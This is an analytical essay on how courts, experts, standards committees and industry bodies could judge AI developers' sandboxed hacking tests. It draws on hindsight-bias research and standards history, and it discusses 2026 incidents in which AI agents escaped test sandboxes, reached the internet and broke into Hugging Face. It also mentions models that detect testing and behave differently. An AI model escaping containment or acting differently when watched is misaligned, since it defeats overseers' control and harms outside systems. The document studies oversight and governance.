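Kamin and Rachlinski reported the best-known experiment on negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could hire an operator to prevent winter floods by raising the bridge. A flood would do $1 million of damage. Under Learned Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%, and the instructions included this threshold.

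One group heard the evidence as if at a planning meeting before any flood, and 24% (6 of 25) wanted to hire the operator. The others heard almost identical evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and 57% (29 of 51) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge also warned about half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of those who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

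The students decided alone, without deliberating, and nobody told them that the plaintiff has the burden of proof. The evidence also put the risk close to the threshold. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, though never as high as the new bridge. A small shift in a student's estimate could therefore change their verdict. Hindsight would probably matter less where the evidence pointed clearly one way. The experiment can't show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, in which case the planning group was too relaxed.

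An accident can also be real evidence about the earlier risk, and *Hindsight Evidence* criticises courts for not considering this use of it systematically. Suppose a juror starts out thinking that the yearly chance of a damaging escape was equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. Once she learns that an escape happened within the year, she should be about 98% confident in the higher figure, since

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 0.98

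That is sound reasoning about the risk. But the developer did not have this information when it ran the test, and negligence law judges the developer by what it should have known then. A jury deciding whether OpenAI's staff were careless on June 27 would have to set aside what the agents did in July. On this evidence, a judge's instruction to do so would not help much.

### Are judges any better?

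Most judges have little scientific training. Hans cites a study in which about 7% of federal judges had majored in science or technology at college. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state judges about the *Daubert* factors for screening experts. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. They gave more weight to general acceptance, the one factor that lets a judge rely on the field's opinion, so many judges may already be doing something like what Cheng recommends.

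Later research is more favourable to judges. Garrett, Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Judges and Forensic Science Education*, surveyed judges about methods such as bite-mark and DNA comparison. CSAFE (2025), a research centre on forensic statistics, reports that the judges on average underestimated the error rates of most of these methods, but much less than lay people and lawyers did, and less than some forensic practitioners. Judges with more training reported excluding more evidence, but they may have been stricter without being more accurate.

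Legal experience seems to offer little protection against hindsight bias. For *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors. The judges were somewhat less swayed than lay people by how a choice was worded, and somewhat less likely to reverse a probability, as in the example of the alerts. They did no better on hindsight bias. When they read about a case and learned how its appeal had ended, they tended to say that this outcome had been the most likely one all along. The judge who tries California's suit against OpenAI without a jury will be open to the same error.

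*Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (Faigman, 2025) proposes that independent specialists review expert reports for the court, as they would review a paper for a journal. Faigman had already tried to sell this service through a company, which closed in 2020. Many lawyers wanted reviews that supported their side, and several judges told him they would rather use a non-profit body. The idea suits AI cases because a review can take weeks instead of the two years the breast implant panel needed. But the reviewers would need access to the developer's logs, and they would come from the same small field as the witnesses.

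### From bridges and DNA to AI agents

None of these studies tested anyone on evidence about AI. Hindsight bias is the finding most likely to apply to AI cases, because researchers have found it in surgeons, nurses and voters as well as students, and nothing about AI agents suggests that judgments about them would be an exception. The size of the effect is much less certain, since a real trial lasts longer than a half-hour experiment and jurors discuss the case with each other.

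The encouraging results on comprehension deserve more caution. The trials of 2000 and 2001 were ordinary felony cases, many of which must have depended on whom the jurors believed. In the DNA experiment, the expert used an established method and could say how many people the test would rule out. An expert on sandbox escapes has no such figure, so jurors who handled the DNA evidence moderately well might do worse with hers.

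### How far AI specialists agree

A court or committee that defers to specialists has to know whether they agree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. Not knowing these concepts may have made them less concerned, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety.

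The disagreement matters less for the hacking tests than it might seem. An engineer who thinks of AI as a tool may see an escape as a configuration error, while a colleague who thinks of it as an agent may see an early sign of something worse. Both could support live monitoring, though the published findings don't cover either group's views on it. A lawyer who cites surveys about human extinction as evidence that the field has no view on sandboxes would be confusing two different questions.

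Specialists have also been poor at predicting how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from AI specialists and from "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The specialists gave AI about a 9% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters about 2%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the specialists gave the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. So specialist knowledge helped, but both groups expected slower progress. A committee of specialists might also underestimate progress when it decides how long a sandbox design will stay adequate.

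### What evaluators say their tests can't show

Evaluators have the most relevant skill for the hacking tests, and several are frank about its limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to infer much from test results about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that there are more sources of variation when a model is part of a system with tools, and more still when several agents work together. The July break-in involved many agents with tools, the hardest of these cases.

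A model may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they think nobody is watching. This weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones, since an agent may have stayed in its sandbox only because it detected the test.

Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators use, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the four days.

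Evaluations are still useful. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, calls their results among the best evidence available on model safety. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they aren't pursuing some goal beyond it. An evaluator can support a specific claim like this much better than a general claim that a model or a sandbox is safe.

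Familiarity with a method may make people overconfident in it. CSAFE reports that some forensic practitioners underestimated error rates more than judges did. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for AI evaluators, and it would be worth doing before a court or agency relies on the evaluators' confidence.

### Why technical skill doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable

Suppose every specialist agreed with the invented figures above, so that an alert has a 9% chance of being real. Someone must still decide whether to stop the test. If stopping costs the developer $20,000 and a real escape would cost outsiders $1 million, the expected loss from carrying on is 0.09 × $1 million, or $90,000, and the developer should stop. But if the developer counts only the tenth of the damage it expects to pay for, its expected loss is $9,000 and it carries on. Both decisions use the same estimate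 of the risk, but they differ on how much outsiders' losses should count, and engineers have no special knowledge of that.

The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that such value judgements also enter the technical work. She called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence "inductive risk". How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Her main example came from studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, where pathologists who looked at the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours risked overly strict regulation, while not counting them risked leaving people exposed to a poison.

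Evaluators face the same choice with ambiguous transcripts. An agent that scans its network may be exploring the puzzle or looking for a way to escape. An evaluator who counts every such scan as an attempted escape will report that the model is more dangerous than an evaluator who counts only clear cases will, though both may be competent and honest.

Richard Jeffrey had answered an earlier version of this argument in 1956. He thought scientists could avoid the value judgement by reporting a probability and leaving others to act on it. This works fairly well for the monitor, because its builders can publish how many escapes it misses and how many false alarms it raises at each setting, and someone else can choose the setting. It works less well for the transcripts, because the evaluator has to classify them before there is any probability to report. A deciding body should therefore ask evaluators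 how they treated doubtful cases and whether treating them differently would change the result.

### Choosing between experts without being one

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He suggested five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the number of other experts who agree with each, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

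A novice who can't follow every step of the experts' arguments can still use them by noticing which expert answers the other's objections. Suppose OpenAI's expert says that monitors raise too many false alarms to be useful, and Hugging Face's expert points to training runs where OpenAI used them anyway. A juror can see whether OpenAI's expert has a reply, though a confident speaker has an advantage here too.

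Counting how many experts agree only helps if their opinions are independent. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion if they would believe whatever he said. Ten engineers who learned to build sandboxes at the same company don't provide ten independent opinions. Credentials are also less informative than in medicine, since no licence or established degree exists for testing frontier models.

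An expert's interests are easier for a lay person to understand, but in this field they rarely distinguish one expert from another. NPR reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, because it needs access to their unreleased models. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, says that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers.

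Goldman thought track records might be a lay person's best evidence of who is an expert, because a lay person can often check whether a prediction came true. AI experts have short records, but a deciding body could start building them with little effort. Before each round of tests, it could ask the developer's engineers and an outside evaluator to write down the chance that an agent will reach the internet, and then compare their answers with the logs. Such escapes are rare, so it would take time to learn much from the records unless the experts also predicted more common events, such as false alarms.

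### Breaking the question into parts

No one reviewed in this section can competently decide the whole question of whether isolation with live monitoring is good enough to certify as accepted practice. The table divides that question into parts and lists what each requires.

| Part | What someone must decide about the hacking tests | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | Could this model get out, and would a test reveal it? | Model evaluation |
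| Containment | Does the sandbox have a route to the outside network? | Computer security |
| Specialist harms | Could an escaped agent help someone make a dangerous pathogen or poison? | Biology or chemistry |
| The whole system | If the sandbox fails, will the monitor, the alert and the duty to halt still work? | Safety engineering |
| Actual conduct | Do staff follow the written rules in every test, including at night? | Organisational audit |
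| Comparing options | How do the costs and expected losses compare, and which estimate changes the answer? | Decision analysis |
| Legal effect | What do the statute, the contract and the duty of care require? | Law |
| Acceptable risk | How much risk may a developer impose on strangers for a better test? | A mandate to speak for those exposed |

The incidents of 2026 called for different kinds of expertise. The flaws that let OpenAI's agents out were computer security problems. An auditor who checked Anthropic's actual network as well as its policy might have caught the open connection. A safety engineer would ask who had the authority to stop OpenAI's test after the June 27 alert, and what would have prompted them to stop it. An excellent model evaluator could have predicted that the agents were capable of escaping and still missed all three problems.

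Expertise in biology and chemistry matters little for an ordinary hacking test, but it would be essential if the same body certified tests of whether a model can help design a pathogen. A standing committee therefore needs a way to bring in specialists for particular tests. It also needs the safety engineer and the decision analyst to combine the specialists' answers, because a security expert may assume that the monitor will catch whatever gets past the sandbox, while the monitor's designer assumes that the sandbox will hold.

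The mandate to speak for the public is a form of authority, not a skill. A legislature gets it through elections, and an agency can get it by statute. A jury has a weaker mandate because its members come from the public but speak for it in only one case. Engineers and company boards don't have one, however well they understand the tests. The people exposed to the risk can't easily speak for themselves, because nobody knows in advance whose systems an escaped agent will reach.

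Whoever holds the mandate should set the acceptable level of risk before the tests begin. Evaluators and security experts could then say whether a particular sandbox and monitor meet it, and an auditor could check that staff use them. A court judging the developer would still know the outcome, but it could compare the developer's conduct with a limit written down before the accident. The experts would also have to record their risk estimates in advance, because in the drawbridge experiment hindsight changed people's estimates of the flood risk even though the 10% limit was fixed for everyone.

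## Standards committees, official and company-run

Unlike a jury, which judges a developer after an accident, a standards committee can write down beforehand what developers should do. Courts, customers and regulators can then compare a company's conduct with the standard. A standard for the hacking tests might cover network isolation, live monitoring and the duty to halt. The committee would need people who know how such tests fail, and many of them work for companies that would have to follow the standard.

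### How an international standard comes about

Many of the best-known technical standards come from two private organisations in Geneva, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Since 2017 they have run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. Its voting members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute, and each country has one vote, so companies like OpenAI and Anthropic can't vote. A company that wants influence joins the national committee that decides its country's vote, and nominates its engineers to the groups that draft the standards. A company with offices in several countries can do this in each of them.

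A standard for hacking tests would normally begin as a proposal from a national body. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote would have to support it, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, would have to promise to provide experts. These experts form a working group that writes the text. Officially, they give their own opinions, not those of their country or employer. The wider committee comments on drafts until its leaders judge that it has reached consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement with "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. One member can't block a text alone, but a few large developers that objected firmly could probably delay or weaken it.

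All national members can then vote on the draft in a twelve-week ballot. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the draft needs technical changes after that, the members vote again in a final eight-week ballot. The process usually takes about three years, and ISO reviews a published standard at least every five years. On that timetable, a proposal submitted when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in would become a standard in mid-2029 and might not come up for review until 2034.

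Some of the delay is useful because it gives people outside the drafting group time to find mistakes, but some of it comes from commercial conflict. The economist Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and linked a slowdown between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts that arose as the internet became a business. Frontier AI is already a business with enormous sums at stake, so a committee on hacking tests would have those conflicts from the start.

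ISO also has a quicker format, the publicly available specification, which needs only a simple majority of the participating members that vote. A specification would suit the hacking tests better than a full standard, since the text would probably need replacing within a year or two.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on standards from JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, which are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. The European procedure resembles the international one, but larger countries' votes count for more, and national bodies must withdraw any standard of their own that conflicts with the adopted European standard.

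The European Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of the end of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. Its experts had to turn legal duties about health, safety and fundamental rights into technical requirements, and they had few existing standards to build on. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. They also allowed publication straight after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote. Skipping the vote saves months but removes the national bodies' last chance to reject a text. The new target for the main standards was the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because of the delay.

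Even finished standards would help little with the hacking tests, because JTC 21 is writing mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A company that follows the standards can be legally presumed to comply with the Act. For general-purpose models, the EU uses a code of practice instead.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A frontier developer can already get certified to one international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company runs its AI work. A company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, including some for testing systems and monitoring them in operation, and the company must justify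 any it leaves out.

The standard contains no limit on dangerous capabilities, no ban on internet access during tests and no deadline for answering an alert. In June 2026 a developer could have complied while reading only a sample of its hacking transcripts, as long as it had assessed the risk and recorded why it considered a sample enough. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate, and its models later reached the internet during tests that the company believed were offline. Even if the certificate covered those tests, the auditors would have been checking mainly whether Anthropic managed its risks in an orderly way, so this doesn't show that they were careless.

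Orderly management matters for part of the hacking problem. When OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert, the technology had worked, and the weakness was in who had to do what next. A good management system should find and correct that kind of weakness, though the standard doesn't guarantee that it will do so before an accident.

### NIST and its AI centre

NIST, the American standards institute, is part of the Department of Commerce and has no power to regulate AI developers. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) groups advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST added a companion document on generative AI in 2024. Both documents are voluntary and, like ISO/IEC 42001, let each company set its own risk limits.

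Its AI centre works on more specific problems. The government founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute now refers to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently the same body under another name. The centre tests models, often by agreement with their developers, and has drafted guidance on preventing misuse and on running benchmark tests.

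NIST can publish faster than ISO because it doesn't need a ballot. It usually issues a draft, invites comments and decides for itself what to change. In October 2026, three months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, NIST and two other agencies published ten practices. These practices are closer to a usable standard for hacking tests than anything the international committees have produced, though no developer has to follow them.

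### Who sits on the committees, and how two of them went wrong

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. This count doesn't show who wrote the text. Companies employ many of the people who understand the technology, but their share of the members also reflects the cost of taking part. Members attend meetings for several years, which a company can treat as part of an engineer's job but a charity has to find the money for. The EU pays a few organisations to speak for consumers, workers and others, but they can only comment on European drafts, not vote on them.

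Two American cases show how companies can misuse a committee. *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler code that most states had made law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for fuel cutoffs. Hydrolevel, a small rival, sold a cutoff with a time delay and had just won an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller executive, John James, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and its chairman, T. R. Hardin, met and worked out a question to send the Society about cutoffs with a delay. The Society passed the question to Hardin, who drafted the answer. It implied that Hydrolevel's design was dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers.

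Hydrolevel had gone out of business by the time the Supreme Court held the Society liable under antitrust law. The Society's leaders had not approved the scheme, and the Society had nothing to gain from it. But the two men had acted with its apparent authority, and the Court thought the threat of liability would give the Society a reason to supervise its volunteers.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned companies that packed a vote on a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt with little change. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Few of the recruits had the technical knowledge to follow the debate, and group leaders told them by walkie-talkie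 when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as ordinary lobbying of government. The Court said that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and when procedures keep interested members from biasing the result.

A committee on hacking tests could go wrong in both ways. A developer's employee might interpret "live monitoring" so that only her company's design qualified, or a few companies might fill the meeting with their own staff. In each American case, though, a competitor had lost sales and so had a reason to sue. If every leading developer agreed on a weak rule for monitoring, they would all save money and none would complain. The losses would fall on companies like Hugging Face, which might not know the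 committee existed. Antitrust law is therefore a better defence against rules that exclude a rival than against rules that are too lenient.

### The companies' own bodies

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes reports on safety practice, funds research and helps its members share information about threats. It does not certify or penalise developers.

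TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a stronger proposal, made in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. A body backed by the US government and funded by the industry would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Most of its board would be independent technical experts. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any model sold in the United States would have to pass them, wherever it came from. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

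On September 24, The Information reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were going ahead with a standards body without government oversight. The labs had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the companies were already in talks before Amodei published his September 12 essay calling for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes the name as tentative and notes that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

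*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a longer account of the same report. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed a joint public-private regulator, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and set up a system for accrediting auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

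No reliable source had reported by early December 2026 that the Authority had launched. One news aggregator described a launch, but this is unconfirmed. The Authority also has no confirmed leader. For its senior posts, the working group had discussed Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to 李, the group had not yet approached everyone on the list. The plan to accredit auditors is the best indication so far of what the Authority would certify.

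On September 29 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls are meant to keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and agree on best practices. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

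CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met officials on December 3 and agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by January 31, 2027. If the six companies adopted the same minimum for hacking tests, a lawyer could cite it as an industry-consensus best practice under California's SB 53, but the meetings would have settled much less if each company wrote its own.

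These groups have overlapping but different members. Anthropic and OpenAI have joined all of them, along with the Paris call for common technical standards. Google has joined all but the Paris call. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the accord, but 李 does not expect the Authority's first round of evaluations to cover the company. Each group's rules may therefore bind a different set of rivals. BetaKit notes that nobody yet knows how the Paris commitments will be enforced.

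### The antitrust suit

Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses may break antitrust law, even if they say the agreement is for safety. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in Northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs hope to represent other subscribers across the country. Their main evidence is that the heads of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on September 12. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked governments to support a slowdown (Huamani, 2026).

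Public statements of support are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, and the companies could argue that they were trying to persuade governments, which antitrust law generally permits. But if the plaintiffs proved a pact to slow down, safety might not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence, because antitrust law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad".

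A standard for sandboxes is easier to defend than a slowdown because it tells developers how to run a test, not how many models to release, and they can still compete to build the best model. The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down on its own. Still, a strict rule could delay releases, and a group of three companies may find it hard to prove that this wasn't the purpose. If a standards organisation notifies the government and follows an open process that balances the interests involved, a 2004 federal law limits the damages it can face, but the limit does not cover the companies that take part.

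Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Altman's approach is quicker, but fear of a lawsuit might lead company lawyers to remove the firmest requirements from a draft.

### What finance did differently

The companies' model for the Authority is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA is private and gets most of its money from fees those firms pay, but it works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Firms that sell securities to the public must generally join it. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment, must approve most of them, and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals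 court found in a preliminary ruling, *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

That supervision also helps protect against antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), an investor challenged the fixed commissions that the exchange's members charged. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the commissions, largely because the SEC had the power to supervise them and had used it. The planned AI authority would have no supervisor, so it could not rely on the same argument.

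Accounting comes closest to having standards that are "generally accepted". The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes most of the "generally accepted accounting principles" that American companies follow, although the name suggests a description of what most accountants do. Congress gave the SEC the power to set accounting rules for listed companies, but the SEC recognises the board's rules instead of writing its own. The board's seven members work full time and must give up their previous jobs. Since 2002 the board has been funded mainly by compulsory fees on listed companies, so it doesn't have to ask them for donations.

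Even this board has given way to pressure. In 1993 it proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have lowered their reported profits. Companies lobbied hard against it, the Senate passed a resolution opposing it by 88 votes to 9, and the board dropped the requirement. It imposed the rule in 2004, after a run of accounting scandals had changed the politics.

Auditing is the closest precedent for the AI plan. Until 2002 the accounting profession's own association wrote the standards for auditing American companies, and the profession largely policed itself. Then the energy company Enron collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while earning more from Enron in consulting and other fees than from the audit. Congress responded by creating a board to write the audit standards for listed companies and inspect their auditors. The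 SEC appoints the board's five members and must approve its rules. Only two members may be current or former certified public accountants. In 2003 the board adopted the profession's existing standards as a starting point, which suggests that Congress was more concerned about who wrote the standards than about their content.

Hassabis's July proposal resembled FINRA, with Washington's backing and a route to mandatory testing. The version the companies were planning in September looks more like auditing before Enron. It might improve on current practice, but no public body could reject its rules or stop a developer from leaving. Government control also has risks. Critics told TechCentral that even the July plan might let Washington switch off models, and a supervisor that answers to politicians may favour some companies over others.

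### Speed and knowledge against independence

The strongest argument for letting companies write the rules is that they can act quickly on information nobody else has. OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their monitoring rules within about six weeks, while an ISO working group might take that long to arrange its first meetings. The companies also hold the logs of escapes, failed alerts and false alarms. Large-scale testing needs expensive computing and staff the labs would otherwise hire, and Hassabis has argued, according to The Straits Times, that most of the money would therefore have to come from industry.

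Nuclear power shows that company-run oversight can work. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant and grade it, and a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premium. Safety at American reactors improved greatly over the following decades. But a federal regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time, so the Institute can't be credited with all of the improvement.

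The chemical industry did worse with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme it launched in the late 1980s, which at first had no outside inspection and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the emissions of thousands of American plants and found in 2000 that members' plants were improving more slowly than those of non-members. Membership may have allowed weak companies to share the reputation of better ones. The AI companies have not said how their Authority would penalise a member, so at present it resembles the chemical programme more than the nuclear institute.

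Critics also doubt the companies' motives. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's later plan for mandatory audits and risk assessments "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argued that large labs can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't. That is a fair point, but it is weaker for the hacking tests. A small company that fine-tunes a modest model has little reason to run thousands of attacks with its safeguards off, and a well-drafted rule could apply only to developers that run such tests.

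A more serious worry is that the Authority would define which models count as frontier models, so it could later apply a standard to developers of open models who had no part in writing it. Their absence would also weaken the Authority's claim to describe what the field accepts. Officials haven't always been more open. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller labs were unhappy when the government kept its rules private after meeting the large developers in August.

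The Authority could fix some of these problems by publishing its drafts with the incident data behind them, giving outsiders a majority of votes, and letting a public agency reject a rule that is too weak. These changes would slow it by weeks, not years. Without them, a court should give little weight to what the Authority's standards leave out, as it should with any custom among a few rivals.

### The people a committee needs

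A committee on hacking tests would need at least one person who has run them, one who attacks networks for a living and one who designs safety systems that depend on human operators. Official committees find it hard to recruit people who have run the tests, because only a few developers, government institutes and independent evaluators employ them, and three years of meetings would take them away from testing models. A company-run body could find them easily, but nearly all of them would be judging the practices of their own employer or a client.

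Drafting requirements is a separate skill. "Developers should monitor evaluations live" is a poor requirement because two auditors could disagree about whether a company had met it. A better one might require the developer to block all outside connections by default, check the block on the day of each test, and stop the run automatically if nobody answers a severe alert within ten minutes. An auditor could verify each part from logs. But justifying the ten-minute limit takes evidence about how fast agents act and how often alerts are false. Developers have most of that evidence, and a committee that can't see it will tend to write "promptly" instead of setting a specific limit.

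The national bodies that vote on international standards may also lack AI specialists. Eswatini's standards authority has been unusually open about this. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that the authority has set up a centre to train its own staff first, and plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001. The authority will consider certifying AI systems only once it has qualified staff, validated methods and suitable accreditation. Larger countries' bodies have more experts, but few of them have seen the sandbox a frontier model runs in.

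Technical members can't decide alone how much risk strangers should bear. Hassabis, now the chair of Google DeepMind, made a similar point on December 4 when he backed AI principles convened by King Charles. He said that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone" (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). A committee could give votes to people from organisations that an escaped agent might reach, such as hospitals and software hosts. These members would need independent advisers so that they didn't have to rely on developers' estimates of how likely an escape was.

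Someone must also answer questions about the standard after publication, which is where the boiler committee failed. Developers will ask whether a monitored gateway counts as isolation, or whether an AI model can serve as the responder to an alert. The committee should publish each answer with the names of the people who wrote it, and nobody whose employer would gain from an answer should draft it. The committee should also reopen the standard after every serious escape instead of waiting for the next scheduled review, so it will need to keep some of its security experts available after publication.

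## Expert panels and government agencies

An expert panel answers a question that somebody else has chosen, whereas a standards committee negotiates the text of a rule. A panel on the hacking tests might consider how reliably live monitoring catches an escaping agent, or whether a careful developer should use such monitoring. Most panels only advise. A government agency can ignore their advice, or turn it into a binding rule if a legislature has given the agency that power.

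### How a panel reaches a finding

Whoever appoints a panel usually also writes its question, and the wording can largely determine the answer. Experts asked whether live monitoring detects escapes would probably say yes, based on the evidence from 2026. To answer whether monitoring protects outsiders, the same experts would also have to consider whether staff stop the test when they get an alert.

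The appointing body then needs members who know the subject but have little to gain from the answer. The National Academies, a private institution that advises the US government, ask candidates about their investments, employers and public statements, and publish the proposed names for comment. They normally exclude anyone with a current financial conflict, unless they can't find the expertise elsewhere. Under a 1972 law, panels that advise federal agencies must have a fair balance of viewpoints and generally meet in public. A balanced panel isn't necessarily independent of the companies involved. For example, a balanced panel on the July break-in might include engineers from both OpenAI and Hugging Face, who would have to be excluded to make it independent.

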